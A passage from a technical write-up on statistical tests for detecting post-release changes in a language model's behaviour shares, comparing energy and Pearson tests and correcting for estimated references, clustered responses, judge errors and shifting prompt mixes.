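The best-known method of that type is Imhof's (1961). It computes the probability as an integral involving the characteristic function, a Fourier transform of the distribution, which is a simple product for a weighted chi-squared sum. The integrand alternates between positive and negative values, which must cancel almost perfectly in the far tail, where the probability is tiny. Das (2024), in *New methods to compute the generalized chi-square distribution*, tested several methods on a sum with three different positive weights. Imhof's method was accurate down to probabilities of about 1 in 1,000. Below that, it gave wrong values, some of them negative. Ruben's series stayed accurate down to about 10⁻³⁰⁸,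 near the smallest number ordinary computer arithmetic can store. Ahmed and colleagues report similar failures for Imhof's method. They find that a later variant by Davies is usually accurate when it produces an answer, though choosing its settings takes trial and error.

Perkins and colleagues reduce the cancellation problem by moving the path of integration into the complex plane, where the integrand decays exponentially. The work needed has an upper limit that depends only on the number of categories and the desired precision, not on the shape of the reference or the value of the statistic. On one core of a 2.2 GHz processor, 100 p-values took 0.1 seconds with 10 categories and 5 seconds with 500, or about 1 and 50 milliseconds each. Each p-value required at most a few hundred evaluations of the integrand and was accurate to at least nine decimal places, far more than an alarm needs.

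A cruder method replaces the weighted sum with a single scaled chi-squared variable that has the same mean and variance. In the example, the scale is Σλᵢ²/Σλᵢ = 0.181 and the number of degrees of freedom is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ² = 1.90. This two-moment approximation needs no eigenvalues, since both sums can be computed from the entries of C. For a statistic of 1.15, it gives a p-value of 0.037, close to the weighted sum's 0.038. But for a statistic of 2.5, it gives 0.0009, while the weighted sum gives 0.0016. A developer who used it to set an alarm with a very low p-value threshold would get nearly twice as many false alarms as intended.

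For a cut-off of 0.05 or 0.01, any of the exact methods is accurate enough. The choice matters more when a developer monitors hundreds of tables and needs a much stricter cut-off for each one. Farebrother's algorithm is then safer than Imhof's, but the accuracy of the limiting distribution becomes a bigger concern.

### Small counts

All these methods calculate the limit distribution, and the real distribution can differ from it when expected counts are small. Suppose there are only two categories, unsafe help at 1% and everything else, and the developer samples 100 responses, so the expected number of unsafe responses is one. If three are unsafe, the limit gives a p-value of 0.044, but the exact binomial probability of three or more is 0.079. Three is the lowest count that triggers an alarm at the 5% level, so the real false-alarm rate is 7.9%.

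A larger expected count improves the approximation less in the far tail. If the developer expects ten unsafe responses in 1,000 and observes 20, the limit gives a p-value of 0.0015, but the exact value is 0.0033. The limit's p-value is too small because the Gaussian approximation is symmetrical and misses the longer upper tail in the count of a rare behaviour.

This affects the five-category test with the discrete distance less, because rare categories contribute little to the statistic. At 1,000 responses, its exact variance when nothing has changed is 0.1239, compared with 0.1237 in the limit. A severity scale that gives more weight to rare harmful responses makes the test more sensitive to harm, but it also makes the statistic depend more on the small counts of those responses, so the limit becomes less reliable.

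Monte Carlo simulation from the reference avoids the problem and needs no new responses from the model or work from the judge. Each simulated sample is five random counts that add up to 1,000, and an ordinary computer can draw 10,000 such samples in well under a second. Perkins and colleagues also suggest simulation when the number of observations is small.

The R package *discretefit* simulates p-values for the same statistic, which it calls "root-mean-square". In its main example, 166 observations in five categories give a statistic of 1.731 and a simulated p-value of 0.0389. The limit formula gives 0.040, which is well within the simulation error. Another example has 20 observations in 50 categories, 48 of which have an expected count of 0.2 each. None of the 10,000 simulated samples reached the observed statistic, so the p-value is 0.0001, the lowest possible with that many simulations.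 *Simulated Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Discrete Distributions*, McCormick's manual for the package, describes the default of 10,000 simulations as suitable for exploratory analysis and advises more for precise results.

The energyGOF package is also designed for energy tests, but it is less useful for behaviour categories. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Univariate Data via Energy* (Haman, 2025) documents the package, which calculates every one-sample p-value by parametric bootstrap. It tests numerical data against a list of standard distributions. The list includes the distribution for yes-or-no outcomes, so the package could test the rate of a single behaviour, but it has no option for several unordered categories.

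Simulation takes so little time here that speed is a weak argument for the limit formula. Castro-Prado and colleagues report a gain of three orders of magnitude, but they measured it for their test of independence, against a competing test that used 999 shuffles of each table. When the competing test also used a limit formula, they found no relevant difference in running time. They give no such comparison for the one-sample test. In that test, the null distribution depends only on the reference and the sample size, so a developer who samples 1,000 responses every week can simulate once and reuse the same alarm threshold, which shuffling doesn't allow. The formula is more useful when sample sizes keep changing, or when a strict cut-off would require very many simulations and the expected counts are high enough to trust the limit.

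## How the test compares with Pearson's in simulations and real counts

The energy test and Pearson's test can differ widely in how many real changes they detect, even when both hold false alarms to 5%. The published comparisons use genotypes, blood groups and survey answers instead of language-model responses, but the arithmetic is the same for any table of categories.

### Simulated genotypes

Castro-Prado and colleagues tested the two methods on a standard problem in genetics. People carry two copies of most genes. If a gene has two variants, with shares θ and 1 − θ in the population, there are three possible pairs, or genotypes. If people have children with partners who are random with respect to the gene, the Hardy–Weinberg law gives the genotypes' shares as θ², 2θ(1 − θ) and (1 − θ)². With three variants there are six genotypes. The shares predicted by the law are the reference distribution.

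The researchers simulated 10,000 samples of 500 people for each setting. They used four references and changed each one in a particular way:

| Reference shares of the genotypes | Simulated change | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 44%, 44%, 11% | The 11% genotype grows | High for both tests |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | The 50% genotype grows | High for both tests |
| 49%, 35%, 7%, 6.25%, 2.5%, 0.25% | The 6.25% genotype grows | Energy slightly below Pearson |
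| Three at 11%, three at 22% | The three at 11% grow | Energy slightly below Pearson |

When nothing had changed, both tests gave false alarms at close to the intended rate with all four references.

The choice of changes slightly favours Pearson's test, because in three of the four models the growing genotypes are less common than most of the shrinking ones. The effect is clearest in the third model, where the growing genotype accounts for 94% of Pearson's statistic but only 70% of the energy statistic, leaving chance variation aside. Much of the noise in the energy statistic comes from the two most common genotypes, which together make up 84% of the population.

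The distance-based method clearly outperformed Pearson's in a separate set of simulations in the same paper, but these concern a different test, of whether two labels are independent (for example, whether the severity of a disease is related to a patient's genetic risk). Its statistic is also a sum of squared differences without Pearson's denominators, but the expected counts come from the row and column totals of the observed table. The simulated tables had 5 rows, 8 columns and only 100 observations. Pearson's test had low power for most sizes of change, and Fisher's exact test had more power, but still less than the distance-based test.

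These tables suited the distance-based method. The simulated dependence changed four cells that together hold 58% of the observations. Many of the other 36 cells were nearly always empty, and the rarest had an expected count of about 0.01. Pearson's statistic divides by the expected counts, so a single observation in a rare cell can outweigh a real change elsewhere. The result is good evidence for leaving out the denominators in sparse tables, but it provides little evidence about a one-sample test with five behaviour categories and 1,000 responses.

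### Genotypes of 427 patients

Castro-Prado and colleagues also applied both one-sample tests to 427 people with schizophrenia. They calculated the expected genotype shares from variant frequencies in a public database of human genomes.

For a DNA site with two variants, the expected numbers of people with the three genotypes were 148.6, 206.6 and 71.8, and the observed numbers were 139, 232 and 56. The energy test and Pearson's test both gave a p-value of 0.027. The three expected shares are fairly similar, so dividing by them, as Pearson's test does, makes little difference.

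The tests disagreed on a site with three variants, where the energy test gave a p-value of 0.24 and Pearson's test gave 0.07. The table below shows the counts expected from the database's variant frequencies of 69%, 26% and 5%.

| Genotype | Expected | Observed | Contribution to energy statistic | Contribution to Pearson's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 203.3 | 214 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| AG | 153.2 | 148 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
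| AT | 29.5 | 16 | 0.42 | 6.15 |
| GG | 28.9 | 34 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| TG | 11.1 | 15 | 0.04 | 1.37 |
| TT | 1.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.07 |

Most of Pearson's statistic comes from the AT genotype, which only 16 people had instead of the expected 29 or 30. The same shortfall accounts for half of the energy statistic, but that statistic is only 0.86 in total, and it would average 0.63 if the reference were correct.

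Neither p-value is below 0.05, and nobody knows whether the population departs from the reference at this site, so the example can't show which test was right. It does show that, in a sample of 427, the energy test can give an unremarkable p-value despite a shortfall of almost half in a category with a 7% share.

On the same patients, the distance-based independence test also gave slightly weaker evidence than Pearson's. For the relation between how chronic the illness was and genetic risk score, its p-value was 0.045 and Pearson's was 0.025. The expected counts in that table were not small, so the distance-based test no longer had the advantage it showed in the sparse simulations.

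### Stronger claims for the undivided sum

Perkins, Tygert and Ward make a much stronger case for the same statistic, which they call the root-mean-square, in *Some deficiencies of χ2 and classical exact tests of significance* (2014). They argue that using only Pearson's test is no longer appropriate. Their 2011 preprint has a blunter title, *χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance*. They calculate all the tests' p-values by simulation, so the differences they find don't come from a poor chi-squared approximation.

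One of their examples uses blood-group data on 8,297 people. Nine versions of the Rhesus genes can form 45 pairs, many of them very rare. When the researchers tested the counts against the Hardy–Weinberg law, the root-mean-square test gave a p-value of 0.039 and Pearson's test gave 0.693. They estimated the reference from the same data, so the test differs slightly from one with a reference fixed in advance.

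A simulation with a fully known reference is closer to the monitoring problem. In the reference, two categories have a share of 25% each, and the others split the remaining half equally. In the simulated data, the first category rises to 37.5%, the second falls to 12.5%, and the rest stay the same. The root-mean-square test needed about 185 observations to reach a p-value of 1% or less in 99% of simulations, however many categories there were. Pearson's test needed 90% more with 16 categories and over 300% more with 128 or more.

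The extra categories contain no information about the change, but each one adds noise to Pearson's statistic. Perkins and colleagues point out that people can therefore make any model seem to fit by adding enough irrelevant, improbable categories. A developer could do this by accident, for example by expanding a judge's list of labels from five to fifty when most of the new labels hardly ever apply. Pearson's test would then be less likely to detect that refusals had doubled.

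In ten of the paper's 14 simulated examples, the root-mean-square test was the best of four tests at every setting, and in the other four it was the best at some settings. The paper acknowledges that these examples may not represent all applications. Many of its reference distributions have dozens or hundreds of categories, and the changes often affect the most common ones.

The same paper also contains the clearest demonstration that the result can go the other way. It uses a survey of 335 matched pairs of Asian Americans, one born in the United States and one abroad, who rated their own health. The null hypothesis is that the table is symmetric. For example, pairs in which the US-born person answered "good" and the foreign-born person "very good" should be as common as the reverse. There were 43 of each, and no test found any asymmetry. The researchers then altered the data in two ways:

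| Altered cells | Before | After | Root-mean-square p-value | Pearson's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very good" paired with "good", in each order | 43 and 43 | 56 and 30 | 0.014 | 0.109 |
| "Good" paired with "fair", in each order | 11 and 8 | 19 and 0 | 0.131 | 0.0015 |

The first alteration moves 13 pairs between common cells, and only the root-mean-square test detects it at the 5% level. The second moves 8 pairs between uncommon cells, and only Pearson's test detects it.

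### Absolute and relative changes

The two literatures are therefore consistent. The energy test responds to absolute changes in a category's share and Pearson's test to relative ones, so which test performs better depends on which categories' shares change.

Two hypothetical changes to the earlier five-category reference show both outcomes. In the first, 30 of 1,000 responses move from correct answers to refusals. In the second, unsafe help doubles from 10 responses to 20, while correct answers and clarifying questions each fall by 5, giving counts of 795, 120, 45, 20 and 20.

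| | 30 correct answers become refusals | Unsafe help doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Energy statistic | 1.80 | 0.15 |
| Energy p-value | 0.008 | 0.66 |
| Pearson's statistic | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Pearson's p-value | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Power of the energy test | 77% | 8% |
| Power of Pearson's test | 64% | 68% |

The last two rows give the approximate probability of an alarm at the 5% level if these were the true shares after release and the developer drew a new sample of 1,000. When unsafe help doubles, the energy test raises an alarm about 8% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if the model had not changed.

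The ten extra unsafe responses put the count more than three standard deviations above expectation, which is strong evidence on its own. But they add only 10²/1,000 = 0.10 to the energy statistic. The number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 12.6, so an ordinary fluctuation of that size adds 0.16. Because the energy test adds both on the same scale, random variation in correct answers hides the increase in unsafe responses.

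Pearson's denominators fix this, but they also introduce the noise from rare categories that Perkins and colleagues complain about. *Hypothesis Testing For Densities and High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017) traces this noise to the smallest expected shares, which dominate the variance of Pearson's statistic when there are many categories. As a compromise, it proposes dividing by either the expected share or one over the number of categories, whichever is larger.

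*Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) describes another compromise, due to Valiant and Valiant. This test handles the largest category and the rarest ones separately. For the rest, it divides each squared difference by the expected share raised to the power 2/3, where the energy test uses the power 0 and Pearson's test uses the power 1. For every reference, it needs nearly the fewest observations possible to detect a change of a given size in the worst case.

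But "size" here means total variation distance, the largest change in the share of any group of categories. By that measure, an increase in unsafe help from 1% to 2% is as large as an increase in refusals from 12% to 13%, though few developers would treat the two as equal. The compromise with a minimum denominator has a similar problem when there are only five categories, because the minimum is then 20% and refusals and unsafe help get the same weight.

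No choice of weights gives the most power against every change. *Tests for multivariate normality* (Ebner and Henze, 2020), a review, cites a theorem that any test meant to detect every kind of change has good power in only a limited number of directions. Five categories have only four independent directions, so a test can have reasonable power in all of them, but it still has to give up some power in one to gain power in another.

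### Estimating power in advance

A developer can calculate the power of the energy test before release for any change that would matter. Write q for the true shares after release, p for the reference and p̂ for the observed shares. The difference p̂ − p is the real shift, q − p, plus the sampling error, p̂ − q. Its squared length therefore has three parts:

Σ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² = Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² + 2Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)(p̂ᵢ − qᵢ) + Σ(p̂ᵢ − qᵢ)².

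The first part is a fixed number, Δ. The second is approximately normal with mean zero. The third becomes negligible next to the second as the sample grows. Ebner and Henze present this argument for a broad family of squared-distance statistics, and for categories it gives

power ≈ Φ((nΔ − c)/(σ√n)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, c is the alarm line for the energy statistic, and

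σ² = 4[Σqᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² − (Σqᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ))²].

For the 30 extra refusals, Δ is 0.0018 and σ is 0.0439. With 1,000 responses and an alarm line of 1.04, the formula gives a power of 71%. The table's 77% is higher because the formula leaves out the third part, which can only increase the statistic.

This omission matters much more for small shifts. When unsafe help doubles, the formula gives a power of less than one in a million. That can't be right, since even an unchanged model sets off the alarm 5% of the time. The normal approximation assumes that the real shift is large compared with the sampling error, which is not true here.

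Perkins, Simon and Tygert, in *Computing the asymptotic power of a Euclidean-distance test for goodness-of-fit*, offer a better approximation for small shifts. They let the shift shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that it stays comparable to the sampling error and all three parts survive in the limit. The energy statistic then approaches

λ₁(Z₁ + ζ₁)² + … + λₖ₋₁(Zₖ₋₁ + ζₖ₋₁)².

This is the weighted sum from the limit theorem with a shift ζ added to each normal variable. Each ζ is the size of the real change along one eigenvector, in standard deviations. This gives 8% for the doubling of unsafe help and 79% for the extra refusals. The 79% is slightly too high because the method uses the reference's variances, and refusals vary more at a share of 15% than at 12%.

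Simulation avoids these approximations. The developer draws several thousand samples from the changed shares and counts how many cross the alarm line. The formula still gives a useful first estimate of the sample size. By that estimate, detecting a doubling of unsafe help 80% of the time takes about 9,900 responses, or roughly 7,500 if the third part is included. Pearson's test needs only about 1,400 to do the same.

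### Exact tests for the rare categories

The worst behaviours are usually the rarest, so the developer shouldn't rely on the energy test with the discrete distance alone. Basing the distances on a severity scale helps, but the developer then has to justify the scale's values.

For rare categories, Perkins and colleagues suggest using the log-likelihood-ratio test, or G², alongside Pearson's. Its statistic is twice the sum of each observed count times the logarithm of observed over expected. It isn't a reliable safeguard here. For the counts 795, 120, 45, 20 and 20, G² is 8.3, and the usual chi-squared approximation gives a p-value of 0.08. At a cut-off of 0.05, neither recommended test would flag the doubling of unsafe help.

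An exact binomial test on the unsafe category alone does much better. Its p-value for 20 unsafe responses is 0.0033, as in the earlier example of small counts. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by five to allow for a test on every category, raises it only to 0.016. The binomial test is stronger because it is one-sided and ignores the noise in the other four categories. It also needs no large-sample approximation.

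Exact tests on single categories can't replace the energy test either. In the original example, the smallest of the five two-sided exact p-values is about 0.02, for correct answers, and it rises to 0.10 after correction for the five tests. The energy test gave 0.038 because it combines the fall in correct answers with the increases in other categories.

A reasonable plan is to run the energy test on the whole table and a one-sided exact test on each category where an increase would be serious. With unsafe help and fabricated claims as the serious categories, there are three tests, and each gets a third of the 5% false-alarm rate:

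| Test on 1,000 responses | Alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy test, all categories | Statistic above about 1.49 | 1.7% |
| Exact test, unsafe help | 18 or more responses | 1.4% |
| Exact test, fabricated claims | 31 or more responses | 1.3% |

Together, the tests give a false alarm at most 4.3% of the time. The exact test for unsafe help detects a doubling about 71% of the time, compared with 85% if it were the only test and its false alarm rate could be as high as 5%. Testing all five categories separately, with a 1% limit on each, would raise its alarm threshold to 19 responses and lower its power to 62%. It is therefore better to decide before release which increases would be serious, test for those separately, and use the energy test for the other categories.

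The correction makes the energy test less sensitive too. Its alarm line rises from 1.04 to about 1.49, so the original example, at 1.15, no longer sets off an alarm. Neither do its 15 unsafe responses or 25 fabricated claims. A developer who thinks that pattern is worth investigating needs a larger sample or has to accept more false alarms.

Balakrishnan and Wasserman similarly use the Bonferroni correction to combine versions of one test with different settings, and they report only a small loss of power if the settings are well chosen. Because the reference is known, a developer can also simulate all three tests together and adjust the alarm lines until the combined false-alarm rate is as close to 5% as possible with whole-number counts.

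For very rare behaviours, a sample of 1,000 responses is too small for any of these tests. If the reference rate is 0.1%, the expected count is one, and under the same correction the exact test raises an alarm only if at least five responses show the behaviour. It would detect a doubling of the rate only about 5% of the time. With 10,000 responses, the expected count is ten again and the power returns to about 70%.

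## Conditions the test assumes and how to correct for them

The energy test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the reference shares are exact and the sampled responses are independent. Even then, an alarm is evidence about the model only if the judge makes the same errors as before and users send the same kinds of prompts. Real deployments break all these conditions to some degree. A developer can calculate most of the effect on the test and correct for much of it.

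### A reference estimated from a sample

The shares from an evaluation have chance errors of their own. If a category has probability p, its share varies with variance p(1 − p)/m in an evaluation of m responses and p(1 − p)/n in a deployment sample of n. The two errors are independent, so the variance of the difference is the sum of these, which is 1 + n/m times what the one-sample test allows for. The covariances grow by the same factor. When nothing has changed, the energy statistic therefore follows

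(1 + n/m)(λ₁Z₁² + … + λₖ₋₁Zₖ₋₁²).

*An Efficient and Distribution-Free Two-Sample Test Based on Energy Statistics* (Huang and Huo, 2017) proves a general version of this result for points in ordinary space. The proof also covers behaviour categories, because they can be represented as the corners of a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. The discrete distance between two categories is then the straight-line distance between their corners. Its statistic leaves out pairs that match a response with itself, but this doesn't affect the factor.

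A test that treats the evaluation's response frequencies as exact counts their chance errors as changes in the model. With equal numbers of evaluation and deployment responses, this doubles the average test statistic when the model hasn't changed. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time then gives them 17% of the time with two response categories and 49% with ten equally likely ones. Collecting more deployment responses makes this worse. With 5,000 evaluation responses and 100,000 deployment responses, the average statistic is 21 times too large, and the two-category test gives a false alarm 67% of the time.

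The repair is to use the two-sample form of the statistic,

nm/(n + m) · Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̃ᵢ)²,

where p̃ᵢ is the share in the evaluation. This follows the original weighted sum again, with the λs calculated from the pooled shares of both samples. In the five-category example, the p-value of 0.038 rises to about 0.06 if the reference comes from 5,000 responses, so the alarm disappears. The multiplier nm/(n + m) is never larger than m, which means that no amount of traffic can make up for a small evaluation. With 5,000 and 100,000 responses, it is 4,762.

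Fitting a parameter of the reference to the deployment data causes the opposite error. It makes the statistic too small, so the uncorrected test misses real changes. Part II of the paper by Perkins and colleagues covers this case.

### Responses from the same conversation or user

Deployed responses often come in groups. Someone who asks one medical question is likely to ask another, and a model that has refused once may keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. If each group contributes N responses to the sample and any two responses in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of a share grows by a factor called the design effect,

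1 + (N − 1)ρ.

When conversations have ten turns each and turns within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times what it would be if the turns were independent. The table shows the false-alarm rates of tests that ignore this inflation, next to those from an estimated reference. The last two columns use the five-category example and assume that the inflation is the same for every category.

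| Situation | Variance factor | Two categories | Energy test, five categories | Pearson's test, five categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Evaluation ten times the deployment sample | 1.1 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Evaluation the same size | 2 | 17% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten turns per conversation, correlation 0.2 | 2.8 | 24% | 31% | 50% |

The energy test is affected less than Pearson's because most of its chance variation lies in one direction, between correct answers and everything else. Pearson's test weights all four directions equally, so the extra noise from each one adds up.

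The effect of clustering depends on how many responses from the same group end up in the sample. A provider that draws 1,000 responses at random from millions of conversations will rarely draw two from the same one, so clustering by conversation hardly affects the test. Clustering by user can still matter. If one automated customer accounts for 5% of traffic, it contributes about 50 of the 1,000 responses, and with a correlation of 0.2 between them the design effect is about 1.5. The problem is worst for a business with few users, or for a developer who samples whole conversations because they are easier to judge.

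Good estimates of ρ for behaviour in live traffic are hard to find, but evaluations give some idea of its size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared naive standard errors with clustered ones, which add the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one, so the variance was 9.3 times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio of standard errors was 1.88, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. These scores come from 2024 models, but they suggest that a correlation of 0.2 would not be unusual.

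Repeated labels from a judge are even more alike. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models judge each of 250 answers ten times under three prompts. On a subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between labels of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten labels were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At those correlations, a developer who judges 100 responses ten times each has the equivalent of 107 to 181 independent labels.

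The simplest fix is to draw one response per conversation, or one per user if users differ a lot. Someone with 500 turns then counts as much as someone with one, which changes what the shares measure. The developer therefore has to build the reference the same way.

To keep all the responses, the developer can adjust the null distribution. In 1981, J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott showed how to do this for Pearson's test in surveys that interview several people in the same household or town. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019) explains that clustering changes the limit of Pearson's statistic from a chi-squared distribution to a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, like the limit of the energy statistic. Rao and Scott's first-order correction divides the statistic by the average weight, which the analyst can estimate from the design effect of each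 category. Their second-order correction also accounts for differences between the weights, but it needs the full covariance matrix of the shares. Neither correction requires a model of how the groups arise. *New improved estimators for overdispersion in models with clustered multinomial data* (2015) also notes that a suitable estimate of the design effect is enough to correct the covariance matrix.

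The energy test already uses a weighted sum, so clustering only changes its weights. For each conversation c, let u be the list of observed counts minus the counts expected from the reference. The corrected covariance matrix is

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ uᵤᵀ, summed over conversations, where uᵤᵀ stands for the table of products of every pair of entries in u,

and its eigenvalues replace the λs. This allows for refusals clustering more strongly than fabricated claims, for example, which a single design effect cannot do. The estimate is reliable only with many conversations, however, and because Ĉ depends on the deployment data, the developer can no longer calculate the alarm line in advance.

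A bootstrap that resamples whole conversations does not need the matrix, as long as it compares each resampled set of shares with the observed shares. *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* reports that, in a simulated regression problem with five groups of five observations, a test that ignored the groups gave false alarms 10% of the time and the bootstrap gave them 4% of the time.

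The corrections for clustering and for an estimated reference are additive. If the 1,000 responses in the example came from 100 conversations, with a correlation of 0.2 between responses in the same conversation, and the reference came from 5,000 independent responses, the variance factor would be 2.8 + 0.2 = 3. The p-value would then be about 0.30 instead of 0.038.

### Errors by the judge

A judge with constant errors doesn't cause false alarms, but it makes real changes harder to see. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation for two categories. Applied to unsafe help, it is

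judged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it passes. The factor in brackets, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags responses at random.

Suppose a judge flags 80% of unsafe responses and 2% of safe ones, so J is 0.78. If the rate of unsafe responses doubles from 1% to 2%, the share the judge flags rises only from 2.8% to 3.6%. The measured change is about a fifth smaller than the real one, and the false flags add noise. With 1,000 responses, a one-sided exact test would detect the doubling 85% of the time with a perfect judge but only 36% of the time with this one.

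With more than two categories, a confusion matrix M replaces sensitivity and specificity. Its entry in row a and column b is the probability that the judge assigns label a to a response that belongs in category b. If the true shares change from p to q, the judged shares change by M(q − p), which can be zero even when p and q differ. For example, a judge that labels every confident fabrication as a correct answer will not detect a shift from correct answers to confident fabrications.

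The test raises false alarms when the judge's confusion matrix changes between evaluation and deployment. Suppose the true rate of unsafe help stays at 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe responses in the evaluation and 1.5% in real traffic, where conversations are longer and messier. The judged rate rises from 1.3% to 2.3%, which looks like a near doubling of unsafe help.

The developer can cause such a change by switching judges. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), two judges graded the same 382 answers from a system that writes database queries. They disagreed on 52, and in 47 of those cases the same judge was stricter, usually calling an answer unfaithful where the other saw a minor issue. Replacing one judge with the other would have changed the share of answers flagged as unfaithful by 11 percentage points. Rewording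 the judge's instructions can also shift the results. The original judge flagged too many answers, and every new prompt the team tried made it flag too few.

A judge's errors can depend on how the responses are written, so keeping the judge and its instructions fixed doesn't fully solve the problem. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure". For example, if an update makes the model wordier, a judge that favours long answers will score its responses more leniently, even when the prompts are identical.

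*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions with known answers, and language models judged whether their responses were right. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
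| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In mathematics, the raw labels show a clear difference between two models that are almost equally accurate. In monitoring, that would be a false alarm. In biology, the raw labels rank the two models in the wrong order. The judge's J there was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Two versions of one model should differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, so the biology result is the extreme case. But even in mathematics, where the difference in J was small enough to be chance, the raw labels were off by about five points.

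The third row of the table uses the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which solves the equation above for the true rate. For several categories, the correction multiplies the judged shares by the inverse of M, with M estimated from responses that people have also labelled. In a simulation with six categories, 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the judge put an average of 39.8 items in a category that really had 50, and the correction raised this to 53.7. The correction also made the estimates much noisier, increasing the standard error for the largest category from 3.4 to 11.8.

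Lee and colleagues prove that their correction, unlike several alternatives, still works when the true rates change between the labelled data and the data being judged, which is necessary for monitoring. But the proof assumes that the judge's error rates for each true label stay the same, and Fiedler's models violate this assumption. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could break it, and suggest estimating separate confusion matrices for short and long responses.

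Fiedler gets better results by labelling some of each model's own responses. PPI++, the method in the last row of the table, starts from a model's human-labelled rate and adjusts it by how much the judge's rate on the full sample differs from its rate on the labelled part. To use this for monitoring, people have to label a random sample of deployed responses as well as evaluation responses, and the null distribution has to include the extra sampling error from these labels.

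Any correction of this kind needs many human labels when the behaviour is rare. In the example with J = 0.78, suppose people have checked 500 safe responses to estimate how often the judge wrongly flags them. Uncertainty about that one error rate gives the corrected rate of unsafe help a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. To reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 32,000 safe responses.

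Having people read every response that the judge flags takes much less work. That is about 28 responses in 1,000, of which about 8 will be unsafe. If the developer also counts only confirmed cases in the evaluation, false flags no longer matter, and the chance of detecting a doubling rises from 36% back to about 73%. The comparison still assumes that the judge misses the same proportion of unsafe responses before and after release. To check that, people need to read some unflagged responses too.

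### A different mix of prompts

Suppose a model refuses 2% of coding prompts and 20% of medical ones. In an evaluation with equal numbers of each, it refuses 11%. If 90% of real prompts are about coding and the rest are medical, it refuses 3.8%. The energy test will flag this difference even in a small sample, although the model hasn't changed.

A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a change in the model. If the model starts refusing 10% of coding prompts, up from 2%, just as coding grows to 90% of traffic, the overall refusal rate is still 11%. Even with a constant mix, opposite changes can cancel out, as in the earlier example of harmless and dangerous requests. Dolin and colleagues raise the same concern about clinical models, whose average accuracy can hide a decline for one group of patients. They propose separate tests for a change in the inputs and a change in how inputs relate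 to outcomes.

If the developer can sort prompts into types, the most direct correction is to adjust the reference. Averaging the refusal rates for each type, weighted by its share of real traffic, gives the expected 3.8%, and the test then compares the observed shares with that. The developer could instead weight deployed responses to restore the 50/50 mix, but each medical response would then count five times and each coding response 0.56 times, making 1,000 responses about as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

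An adjusted reference still can't reveal changes that cancel. For that, the developer can calculate an energy statistic within each type and add them up:

Σ n_g Σ(p̂ᵢ_g − pᵢ_g)²,

where g stands for the prompt type, n_g for the number of deployed responses of that type, and the inner sum runs over behaviour categories. When nothing has changed, this follows a weighted sum of the same form as before, with the eigenvalues for all the types together. Changes in the mix don't affect it, and opposite changes add up instead of cancelling. The cost is lower power against a small change that is the same everywhere, because every type brings its own noise. The evaluation also needs enough prompts of each type, since the 1 + n/m problem now applies to each one separately.

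Both corrections depend on the list of prompt types. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two conditions for reweighting to work. Outcomes must relate to inputs in the same way in both datasets, and the original data must cover everything in the new data. If users start uploading legal contracts and the evaluation had none, reweighting can't estimate the refusal rate for them. Types can also be too broad. "Medical" may cover general questions in the evaluation but mostly dosage questions in real traffic, so refusals rise within the type even though the model is the same. A gap that remains after reweighting is therefore a reason to examine the prompts before concluding that the model changed.

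Sending the same fixed prompts before and after release rules out a change in the mix of prompts as an explanation. It also reduces chance variation, because only the answers vary. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. One third of the variance then comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the randomness of the answers. If the developer knew the model's expected rate on a fixed set like this, the ordinary test would give false alarms 1.6% of the time instead of 5%, and it would miss changes that it could have detected. To correct this, the developer needs several answers to each prompt to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

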